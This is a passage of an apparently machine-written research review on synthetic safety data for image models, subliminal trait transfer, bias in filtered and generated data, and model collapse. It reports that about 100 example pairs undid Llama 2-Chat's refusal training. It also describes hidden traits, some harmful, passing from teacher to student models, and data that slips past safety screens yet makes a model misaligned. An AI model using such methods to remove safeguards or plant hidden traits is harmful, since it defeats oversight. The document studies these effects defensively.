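Safe-CLIP is the best-known use of synthetic safety data with images. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) made it by fine-tuning an already trained CLIP model, because they considered cleaning web data at full scale ineffective in practice. When Friedrich and colleagues used Safe-CLIP as a text encoder, it lowered the unsafe output rate.

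A language model rewrote the captions of real photographs from COCO, adding one of twenty kinds of unsafe content to each while keeping the rest of the scene. An image generator then made an image from each new caption. This produced 165,000 sets, each with a safe image, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image.

The language model was Llama 2-Chat, which its developers had trained to refuse such requests. About 100 example pairs were enough to undo that training. So making this kind of safety data requires building a generator of harmful material, which no developer could lawfully do for CSAM.

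The training objective has four terms. Write T for the text encoder in training, V for the image encoder, and T₀ and V₀ for frozen copies of the originals. For set i, the safe caption and image are tᵢ and vᵢ, and the unsafe ones are tᵢ* and vᵢ*. One term pulls unsafe items towards the original embeddings of their safe counterparts:

−(1/N) Σᵢ [ cos(T(tᵢ*), T₀(tᵢ)) + cos(V(vᵢ*), V₀(vᵢ)) ]

Another keeps safe items where they were:

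−(1/N) Σᵢ [ cos(T(tᵢ), T₀(tᵢ)) + cos(V(vᵢ), V₀(vᵢ)) ]

The other two terms work like CLIP's ordinary training. One matches unsafe captions with safe images and unsafe images with safe captions, and the other keeps safe captions matched with safe images. If training succeeds, the embedding of "a bleeding man on a bench" ends up close to that of "a man on a bench".

This damages the model's ordinary abilities. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) measured average accuracy on 11 recognition tests. It also measured how often each model, given real photographs containing nudity, picked an unsafe caption from a mixture of safe and unsafe ones.

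| Model | Recognition accuracy | Unsafe captions picked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 94.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on the safe pairs only | 67.3% | 93.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 13.0% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 10.7% |

Yousaf and colleagues blame much of the loss on poor pairing. In one set, the safe counterpart of a caption about a gun on a table beside a child describes a cake beside some fruit. Safe-CLIP's training pulls the gun caption towards the cake caption and pushes it away from other safe captions, including better matches. SafeR-CLIP instead pairs each unsafe item with the safe caption closest in meaning and pushes it away only from its unsafe partner. Its training also starts with the easiest pairs.

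SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP had lost. Fine-tuning on the safe pairs alone caused a 7-point drop, so part of the damage comes from further training on a narrow set of everyday scenes. Redirection caused the remaining loss, about 15 points in Safe-CLIP and 7 in SafeR-CLIP.

A CLIP model trained on DataComp's filtered data picked unsafe captions for 87% of the photographs in the same test. The test counts a correct description of a nude photograph as a failure, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that filtering worked poorly. That scoring is reasonable for a search engine or an image generator's encoder, but much less appropriate for a safety filter built on CLIP embeddings, which needs an encoder that can still detect unsafe content.

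*ShieldCLIP* (2026), the successor to Safe-CLIP, labels the safety of text and image separately and covers 28 categories of harm. Its training can therefore treat a pair with an unsafe caption and a harmless image differently from a pair in which both are unsafe. Like Safe-CLIP, it modifies an already trained CLIP model.

### Little of this has reached multimodal pretraining

No published experiment seems to have added synthetic safety data to a multimodal model's pretraining and measured the effect. The 2026 work covers later stages of training. *SafeCap* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a finished vision-language model to describe what is dangerous in an image before it answers. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) is a dataset of safety preferences, which developers use to adjust a finished model. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes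 synthetic vision-language data as basic infrastructure for post-training. One of its examples is SPA-VL, a dataset of about 100,000 image questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* does concern pretraining, but it deleted harmful pairs from LLaVA's data instead of rewriting them. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 of the 558,000 images, and a language model confirmed 7,111 of them after reviewing LlavaGuard's written reasons. A text classifier flagged 892 captions. The study removed 7,531 pairs in total, or 1.3% of the dataset, including 420 caught only by their captions. It did not test safety afterward, and even a LLaVA trained on the cleaned data would keep whatever its reused image encoder and language model had learned earlier.

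The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design, since most developers already recaption their images. The captioner could add a sentence saying what is dangerous or cruel in a picture, and the developer could compare a model trained on such pictures and captions with one trained without them. Developers could also add stories about well-behaved AI to the text that many vision-language models train on alongside images.

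### Showing a model harmful data or hiding it

The argument for showing a model some harmful data is that it has to recognise harm to refuse or warn. Li and colleagues' gain in recall supports this. So does Minder and colleagues' finding that comments on harmful documents protected their models better than leaving those documents out. More surprisingly, Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has a clear concept of it.

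The argument is even stronger for vision-language models, because the danger often appears in the image rather than the question. For example, a model must recognise a knife in a toddler's hand before it can tell a parent to take it away.

However, none of these experiments shows that unlabelled harmful data are useful, because in each one the harmful data came with a label or comment, or the model was later trained against the harm. In Li and colleagues' artificial world, the method that did best was a compromise that removed the most harmful statements and labelled the rest.

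Illegal images must be removed whatever a model might learn from them. Removal also protects against people who modify a model, whereas labelled examples mainly protect against people who try to persuade it through prompts. Labels leave the knowledge in place, so anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to recover it, as Li and colleagues' 79.5% result shows. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models resisted fine-tuning much better because they had never learned the material.

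Labelling is harder to use with image generators. They don't give written answers in which they could refuse, and they learn from captions what to draw when prompted. An honest caption on a violent photograph would probably teach the model to draw violence on request, just as MOSS-Image's captions teach it to draw watermarks on request. Removing harmful images suits these models better, although it had only a limited effect in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues.

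### What a generator can pass on

All these methods need a model to write the data, and its faults can end up in the model trained on that data. Some faults are visible, such as a classifier labeling a medical text unsafe, but others may not be.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A developer instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything but numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining answers and then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also found that harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in this way.

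*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) sets out a geometric explanation. Let d be the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait, and let u be the change in the student's weights from training on the numbers. If u · d > 0, a small enough step along u brings the student closer to the teacher, including in the trait, whatever the data are about. This assumes that both models started from the same weights.

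Hatami and colleagues tested the effect in models that take images. They trained a teacher to prefer pictures of one animal, then had it count coloured shapes and write eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. When the preferred animal was the panda, a student trained on 8,000 of these answers chose it from six animal pictures 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a control student whose teacher had no such preference. That was the largest effect among four models, six animals and two ways of generating the numbers, so it is not typical. When the same teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always writing the most likely ones, the difference was 1.6 percentage points. Teachers passed on preferences for facial features such as beards and hats more weakly, and most of those results could be due to chance.

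The effect can also reach an image generator. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL on number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, then used it as the text encoder of Qwen-Image. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points. Preferences for colours and art styles barely carried over. Teachers told to hate cats also made cats more common, so the training mostly passed on the topic rather than the attitude.

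The evidence suggests that this danger is limited. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when training updates all of a model's weights instead of a small LoRA add-on, and both image studies used LoRA. The effect also depends on context. A student trained with Qwen's usual opening instruction named the wolf in 50% of its answers when that instruction was present and in 13% when it was absent, compared with 9% before training. A model pretrained from random weights shares no starting point with its teacher and updates all its weights, so it should be largely safe from this effect. The risk is more realistic when a developer has a copy of a finished vision-language model write captions and then fine-tunes the original on them.

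Even without subliminal learning, training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to screen a language model's training data by how each example would change the model's weights, instead of by what the example says. Amjith and colleagues examined the weights after training and could identify nearly every student's hidden trait, including traits that never showed in the generated images. Hatami and colleagues recommend testing the student's behaviour as well as its data.

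## Do filters and synthetic data make models more biased?

Filters and generated data can both change the balance between groups of people in the training data. If a filter removes more pictures of women than of men, the next model trains on fewer pictures of women. If a developer trains on pictures from a generator that draws most engineers as men, the new model may learn the same skew. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model or dataset is more skewed than the data it came from. There is fairly good evidence that filters shift the balance, but experiments on generated data have given mixed results.

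### How OpenAI's filters removed more women than men

OpenAI compared filtered and unfiltered versions of GLIDE. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already generated more images of men than women, and the filtered model generated images of almost only men.

The filters judged only the images, so OpenAI could quickly measure what they had removed by counting selected words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14%, while that of "man" fell by only 6%.

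OpenAI suggests two possible reasons. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter for sexual content would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also wrongly flag harmless pictures of women more often than of men. A better classifier would solve only the second problem, and OpenAI does not say how much each contributed.

These word counts seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen from 50% to

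0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) ≈ 47.8%

The filters may have removed far more pictures of women in some categories than in others, which an overall word count would not show. Chance may also explain part of the result, but this is hard to judge because OpenAI does not report how many pictures it compared.

### Weighting images to restore the balance

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more influence in training. It multiplied each image's training loss by a weight, which has much the same effect as repeating the image that many times:

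weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The probabilities come from a classifier trained to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers of images from each. If it gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The table shows the calculation for 200 images.

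| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Images after filtering | 50 | 25 |
| P(unfiltered \| image) | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Images after filtering × weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data. A picture of a dog therefore has a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5 of coming from the unfiltered data, and its weight is (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. Each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the original balance.

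This reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly weak. Suppose it learned exactly which images the filter removes. Each of the 75 remaining images makes up 1/200 of the unfiltered data and 1/75 of the filtered data, so every one of them, cat or dog, would get a weight of 75/200 = 0.375, and the imbalance would stay. A classifier too weak to tell cats from dogs would also fail, because it would give every image a weight of 1. OpenAI wanted a classifier that recognised broad categories but not individual filtering decisions, so it trained a simple linear one on the embeddings of a small CLIP model.

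OpenAI then fine-tuned its filtered model with these weights. On the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier, the fine-tuned model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. In the weighted captions, one of the two words was 1% less common than before filtering and the other 1% more common. The word that stayed less common is presumably "woman", although OpenAI's post lists the two words in the opposite order from its earlier figures.

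The method aims only to undo the filter's effect, so a model trained this way should still draw more male than female chief executives. The method also can't restore the variety of the deleted pictures. Another risk is that the largest weights go to the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones. After a filter for sexual content, these could include many pictures of women in swimwear or underwear, which a developer might not want to emphasise. OpenAI does not report whether the weights made the model's output more sexual.

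### Who passes a CLIP filter

Filters unrelated to safety can also shift the balance. Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, keeping the 30% whose images and captions matched best. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

CommonPool has no labels for the people in its images, so the team had to infer them. They searched captions for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman", and used a program to identify each caption's language. For images, they ran Amazon Rekognition on a sample of 100,000 and analysed the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. They also compared the CLIP embeddings of these faces with those of people in a research database who had stated their own gender and race. These methods measure what a caption mentions or how a program classifies a person's appearance,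 and they leave out non-binary people almost entirely.

Captions with words for LGBTQ identities had much lower pass rates than captions with other identity words. Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also had words for women, while those with "technology", "career" or even "person" passed more often with words for men. CLIP appears to give higher scores to image-caption pairs that fit a stereotype.

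There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more after, so the share of women fell from about 41% to 38%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already under-represented. The result depended on age. Older women were rarer than older men and passed the filter less often, but among people under 20, girls were more common than boys and passed more often.

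The pattern was different for race. By the embedding method, the filter excluded images of Asian people most often, followed by images of White, Latino and Black people. White people made up two thirds of the sample, so under the theory of exclusion amplification, their images should have passed most often.

The differences between languages were larger. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample and had a pass rate of 48%, which implies that they made up about 57% of the filtered data. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest pass rates. Data from websites in Western countries also passed more often than data from websites elsewhere. That gap was smaller among English captions but did not always disappear, so language explains only part of it.

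These comparisons do not prove that CLIP would score the same picture lower if it showed someone from another group. The differences could arise, for example, because some groups appear more often on websites with careful alt text. Either way, a model that uses the filtered data is trained on fewer images of the excluded people.

The CLIP filter removed much of the sexual material that the safety filter had missed, but not all of it. Hong and colleagues looked up the website categories of about 400,000 pairs that had already passed the safety filter. They found 4,104 from sites in a category that covers pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, compared with 30% of all pairs. For the full CommonPool, this implies about 130 million such pairs before CLIP filtering and 33 million after it. The team chose not to open the images, many of which may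 be harmless. When they read the English captions, they found 211 that were sexually explicit, and the CLIP filter kept 11 of these, or about 5%.

Developers also filter generated images, often with reward models, which estimate how much people would like an image. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested five such models on sets of images that varied the gender or race of the people shown, and found that the models scored some groups higher than others. When the researchers adjusted images to raise their scores from two of the models, people of various races increasingly came to look White. Filtering uses the same scores only to choose among finished images, so its effect may be smaller.

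### What deduplication does to the balance

Abbas and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depends on which image SemDeDup keeps from each group of duplicates, so a developer can choose on other grounds. *FairDeDup*, by researchers at Oregon State University and Adobe, makes this choice in a way that keeps more pictures of under-represented people.

The method starts with 110 written descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. It turns each description into a CLIP text embedding and tracks how closely the images kept so far in each cluster match it. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least-represented description. For example, if the images kept from a cluster of doctors include few women, it would favour a picture of a woman.

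To test the effect, the team trained CLIP models on all the LAION-400M pairs they could still download (about 375 million) and on two halved versions, one made with SemDeDup and one with FairDeDup. Accuracy on ImageNet barely differed between the three. They then measured bias in two ways. The first is the difference in recall between two groups:

disparity = recall(group 1) − recall(group 2)

If a model recognises 80% of the female nurses in a test set as nurses but only 60% of the male ones, the disparity is 0.2. The team averaged the absolute disparity over 52 occupations and other roles.

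The second measure concerns image search. For a query such as "a photo of a smart person", the team looked at the top 1,000 results and calculated

skew = ln(share of a group in the results / share of the group in the test set)

If women make up half of the test set but 60% of the results, their skew is ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18. The table gives the skew of the most over-represented group, averaged over 240 queries. The ideal value in every row is zero.

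| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity by gender, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Disparity by gender, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Disparity by skin tone, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Disparity between middle-aged and younger people, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Search skew by gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Search skew by race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
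| Search skew by age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

SemDeDup made gender bias worse on every measure, but its effects on race and age were mixed. FairDeDup undid most of the damage in search and for the worst role, but less of it on average disparity. But on three of the age measures, including the two in the table, FairDeDup did worse than both SemDeDup and the full dataset. The team seems to have trained only one model on each dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

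Deduplication changed the data itself only slightly. In a labelled set of photographs, the share of people who were not perceived as masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. FairDeDup can't balance people whom the clustering has separated, such as male and female dancers in different clusters, because it only selects between images in the same cluster.

### Does an image generator exaggerate the bias in its data?

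Earlier studies had found that image generators exaggerate the stereotypes in their training data, a bias that generated images might pass on to models trained on them. This exaggeration is puzzling, because training rewards a model for matching its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, traced much of the apparent exaggeration to how researchers had compared generated images with the training data.

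The team studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training images whose captions mention the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

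Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated ones. Their share was 25 points below an even split in the training images and 40 points below it in the generated ones, so the bias was amplified by 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. In training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men. The prompts never mention gender, so the fair comparison is with training images whose captions don't mention it either. Among the engineers in those images, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images, so this comparison shows no amplification.

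Prompts and captions can also refer to different people. Training captions with the word "president" often describe the head of a company or club, but Stable Diffusion usually drew a head of state. So the team also selected the training captions that were closest in meaning to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.6 |
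| Only captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Only captions similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

The last row makes the model look less biased than it is, because many of those captions state the person's gender and the model follows that instruction 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.1 points, so even the fairer comparisons leave some amplification unexplained. The team could not measure how much of it came from CLIP's text encoder, whose training data OpenAI has not published. The prompt's wording also affected the gender of the people generated. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

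None of this helps a user who types "an engineer" and gets men in nine images out of ten, but it does suggest a different remedy. Adding pictures of female engineers may achieve little if all their captions say "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type.

More recent evidence also links a model's bias closely to its data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) used a series of models to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M. It counted how often men and women appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular kinds of people. A simple linear fit on these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, but it covers a whole pretraining dataset instead of a small sample.

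Some of the remaining bias arises after training. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes generated images as generally more skewed than the training data. It also cites work that separates the model's own bias from bias caused by guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. A correction that works at one guidance level may fail at another.

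Newer image generators are not necessarily less biased. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that generators that use a large language model to interpret the prompt have a stronger demographic skew than conventional ones, and that the skew grew as prompts became more complex. Part of the skew came from the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer adds to every request, so changing the image data would not remove that part.

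### Training a new model on generated images

If generated images are biased, a model trained on them might become more biased than one trained on photographs. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested this by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the images in two datasets. They generated the replacements with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using each image's original caption as the prompt. They trained CLIP models on about 2.8 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions and two captioning models on COCO.

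Bias rose on some measures and fell on others. For CLIP, the table shows gaps between groups in how often the model found the right image for a caption from Conceptual Captions. For the captioners, it shows how much more easily a program could guess a person's skin tone from the model's captions than from those written by people.

| Model | Measure | Change as generated images replaced real ones |
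|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Gap between men and women | Narrowed |
| CLIP | Gap between lighter and darker skin | Stayed the same |
| CLIP | Gap between age groups | Widened |
| CLIP | Gap between ethnic groups | No clear trend |
| First captioner (ClipCap) | Clues to skin tone | Rose from 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Second captioner (Transformer) | Clues to skin tone | 2.2 at the start and at the end |

About half of the team's measurements for CLIP showed no clear trend.

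Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why bias didn't rise more consistently. The first is that the real datasets were already so skewed that the generated images made little difference. In a labelled part of Conceptual Captions, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. The second is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, especially in groups, so a model trained on its images had less chance to learn what distinguishes men from women or old from young. The team found blurred faces among the generated images but did not test how much they affected bias. If blurring limited the rise in bias, that benefit would disappear with newer generators that draw faces well.

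The choice of prompts may also have kept the bias low. Seshadri and colleagues found little amplification when they prompted Stable Diffusion with captions from its training data. Chen and colleagues used web captions as prompts for CLIP, which is much closer to that test than to what users do. People who post generated images online often use short prompts that don't specify a person's gender or race, so these depend on the model. A web crawl full of such images could therefore be more biased than the datasets in this experiment.

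The experiment was also small. The original CLIP trained on more than 130 times as many pairs, and nobody seems to have repeated the test at close to that scale. More data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on two billion LAION pairs were more biased than models trained on 400 million.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, trained a generator, added its images to the real ones, and then trained image classifiers and a new generator on the mixture. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. The groups were colours of handwritten digits or types of object within a broader class, so the study shows how bias in general might spread but does not measure bias between groups of people.

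Whether bias grew or shrank again depended on the data and the model. With the coloured digits, a skew in the original data did not grow much over the rounds. With small photographs of objects, classifiers trained from scratch became less accurate but treated the groups more equally on two of three measures. This greater equality may have little value, because a gap can shrink when the model gets worse at recognising the groups it used to do well on. Classifiers that started from pretrained weights lost both accuracy and fairness faster. Developers often reuse pretrained parts, so this result is a reason for caution.

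Zhang and colleagues propose that each round multiplies the bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the quality and balance of the generated images, and the model's capacity. Bias would grow if the factor is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. They call this a conjecture and did not estimate the factor from their results, so we can't yet use it to predict what would happen to a particular model.

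Generated images retain many characteristics of the data their generator was trained on. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a separate image generator on each of three large datasets. A classifier identified the source dataset for 77.6% of generated images, compared with 82.0% for real images and 33.3% for guessing. The paper uses "bias" to mean any difference between datasets, such as more outdoor scenes or darker pictures, rather than unfairness between groups. But a generator that reproduces these differences probably also reproduces much of the imbalance between groups of people.

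### Generating people to balance a dataset

Developers can also use generated images to reduce bias, by adding pictures of groups that the real data lack. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) had an image model erase the main person in COCO photographs and paint in a man or a woman, leaving the rest of each scene unchanged. If men and women appear in exactly the same scenes, a model cannot learn that a skateboard or a tie suggests a man.

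The image model has its own stereotypes, such as showing women in brighter clothes, so the team made 30 versions of each picture for each gender and kept the one that best matched the caption, the original objects and the original colours. People judged the objects in or near the person's hands to be similar to the original in 57% of the selected pictures, compared with 9% of versions picked at random.

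The team built two training sets. The first contained the real photographs, plus a generated version of each scene with the missing gender. The second contained only pictures with a generated person, and included both a male and a female version of every scene. To measure bias, the team hid the person in each test photograph and had the model predict the gender from the scene alone. An unbiased model should predict "man" and "woman" equally often. In the table, accuracy is the average precision at recognising objects.

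| Training images | Accuracy | Imbalance in guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Real photographs plus the missing gender | 66.9 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Generated people only | 66.0 | 1.1 to 1 |

Both training sets had equal numbers of men and women in the same scenes, but only training on the second removed most of the bias. The reason seems to be small artefacts in the generated people. In the team's COCO test photographs, men outnumber women by 2.3 to 1. If the training photographs have the same ratio, about 70% of the real people are men and about 70% of the generated people are women, so a model can learn to associate artefacts with women.

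To check this, Hirota and colleagues repainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. This left the person's gender the same, so a model's predictions should hardly change. For the model trained on the mixed set, the ratio of men to women in its predictions fell from 3.7 to 1.5. With another model design, it fell from 3.2 to 0.6, so the model now predicted more women than men. For the models trained only on generated people, the ratio barely changed (from 1.9 to 1.8 and from 2.1 to 2.0).

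This matters for any developer who fills gaps with generated images, as LongCat-Image's developers do when they add generated images of rare concepts to real photographs. If a group of people appears mainly in generated images, a model may link that group with the generator's glossy texture or other flaws. Generating images of the common groups too would weaken the link, but it would also add more artificial data. Hirota and colleagues fine-tuned fairly small models on about 28,000 photographs and treated gender as binary, so it's unclear how strong the effect would be in pretraining.

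### Bias in synthetic captions

Machine-written captions are far more common in training data than generated images, but there is much less research on the bias they introduce. Some of the little evidence comes from Girrbach and colleagues, who used a vision-language model to describe people in LAION-400M. The descriptions rarely included words related to crime, and their tone was mostly positive. The original data linked men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern with crime and negative content more often than expected. Recaptioning may weaken such links, because if a portrait came from a crime report, a captioner given only the image has no access to that context. Even if crime-related words are rare overall, they may still be more common in descriptions of some groups than others.

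Captioners also guess from context. In one of Hirota and colleagues' examples, a captioner trained on ordinary photographs described a man with a frisbee as riding a skateboard, probably because men and skateboards often appear together in its training data. An image generator trained on captions with such errors learns the stereotype as though the picture showed it.

People tend to mention gender in captions mainly when it is unusual, and recaptioning could also change this. If a captioner writes "a man" or "a woman" for everyone, captions for female mechanics will no longer stand out for mentioning gender. But few captions would then resemble the bare prompt "a mechanic", so it is hard to predict whom the model would draw for it.

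No published experiment seems to have settled this by training the same generator on web captions and on synthetic ones and comparing the people in its images. Such an experiment would need little new work, because the *i1* study already trained one generator on captions from five different captioners to see how well each version followed prompts. A researcher could prompt such models with a list of occupations and count the men and women in the images.

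## When does training on generated data cause model collapse?

Chen and colleagues found mixed effects on bias after a single round of training on generated images. Model collapse is the damage that can build up over many rounds, when each model trains on data generated by earlier models.

Models reliably collapse when each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, but developers rarely train models this way. If they keep the real data and add generated data to it, errors usually stay within limits. The extra data may not improve the model, however, and rare content can still disappear.

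### One word for eight different problems

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of the term, three of which concern rising error.

| Meaning of "collapse" | What happens over the generations |
|---|---|
| Rising error (three versions) | The model gets worse at predicting real data: at all, catastrophically, or without limit |
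| Shrinking variance | Outputs become more and more alike |
| Lost rare cases | Common things survive, but unusual ones disappear |
| Lost or blended types | Whole kinds of content vanish or merge with others |
| Invented content | The model generates things that the real data would never contain |
| Worse scaling | Adding data improves the model less than it should |

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a face generator on a growing mixture of real and generated images. Its FID score, where lower is better, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the score had got worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the score had stopped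 getting worse.

The results of other early experiments also depended on how the researchers handled the real data. Hataya and colleagues (2023) kept their dataset the same size and replaced some of it with generated images in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise the result as models deteriorating if the generated share became too high. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that image generators can deteriorate within a few generations if each round adds too little fresh real data.

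### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A bell curve is one of the simplest generative models, with only a centre and a width. Suppose we measure the heights of n people and fit a bell curve to them. We then draw n new heights from the fitted curve, discard the old heights, fit another curve to the new ones, and repeat.

The usual measure of width is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If σ² is the variance of the current curve, the expected variance of the next one is

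(1 − 1/n) · σ²

The loss occurs because we measure each sample's spread around its own mean. That mean always lies a little closer to the sampled points than the true centre does, so the spread comes out slightly too small. After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With 100 people and 100 generations, this is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

so about 63% of the variance has gone. The curve's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, has fallen to about 60% of the original.

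Narrowing the curve reduces the share of rare heights much more than that of common ones. In the original population, about 1 person in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the average. With the narrower curve and the same centre, about 1 in 1,000 is that far from the average. For heights more than three of the original standard deviations from the average, the share falls from 1 in 370 to 1 in 1.4 million.

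Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate a variance. This corrects the underestimate on average but doesn't prevent collapse. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the average variance stays at its original value, but only because a few curves become very wide. In a typical repetition, the variance falls to about 36% of the original after 100 generations.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models, because a developer can't afford to train a sequence of large models many times and average the results. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that refitted bell curves collapse with probability one unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data are kept.

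The centre of the curve also drifts, because each new sample has a slightly different mean. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this drift, not the loss of rare cases, makes the error grow without limit in Shumailov and colleagues' version of the example. A paper can therefore define collapse as the loss of rare cases but prove that the error grows for a different reason.

The bell curve example shows only the effect of limited samples. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), a study of text-only models, lists two other sources of error from Shumailov and colleagues' work. A model may be too simple to represent the data, or its training may fail to find the best fit. Image generators have both problems, so they can deteriorate even with plenty of samples.

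### Replacing old data or adding to them

Now suppose we keep every earlier sample and fit each new curve to all of them. The latest batch makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data, so its errors matter less. In generation i, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of only

1 − 1/(n · i²)

With n = 100 people per batch, the variance is multiplied by 0.99, 0.9975 and 0.9989 in the first three generations. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) prove that it levels off at sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of its original value, which is 98.4% for n = 100. If each generation's data replaces the last, only 36.6% of the variance is left after 100 generations. The real measurements stay in the pool, but they make up only 1% of it by the hundredth generation.

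Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs. The first model trains on T real examples. It then writes new answers for the same inputs, with some random noise of variance σ², and the next model trains on those. If the new answers replace the old ones, the error in generation n is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the new answers are added to the old ones, it is

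σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The answers added in generation i make up 1/i of the data, so their noise shifts the model 1/i as much. Because the error is squared, that noise contributes 1/i² as much to it. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle row, each generation trains only on synthetic answers, but on as many answers as the bottom row has in total.

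| Data for each new model | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
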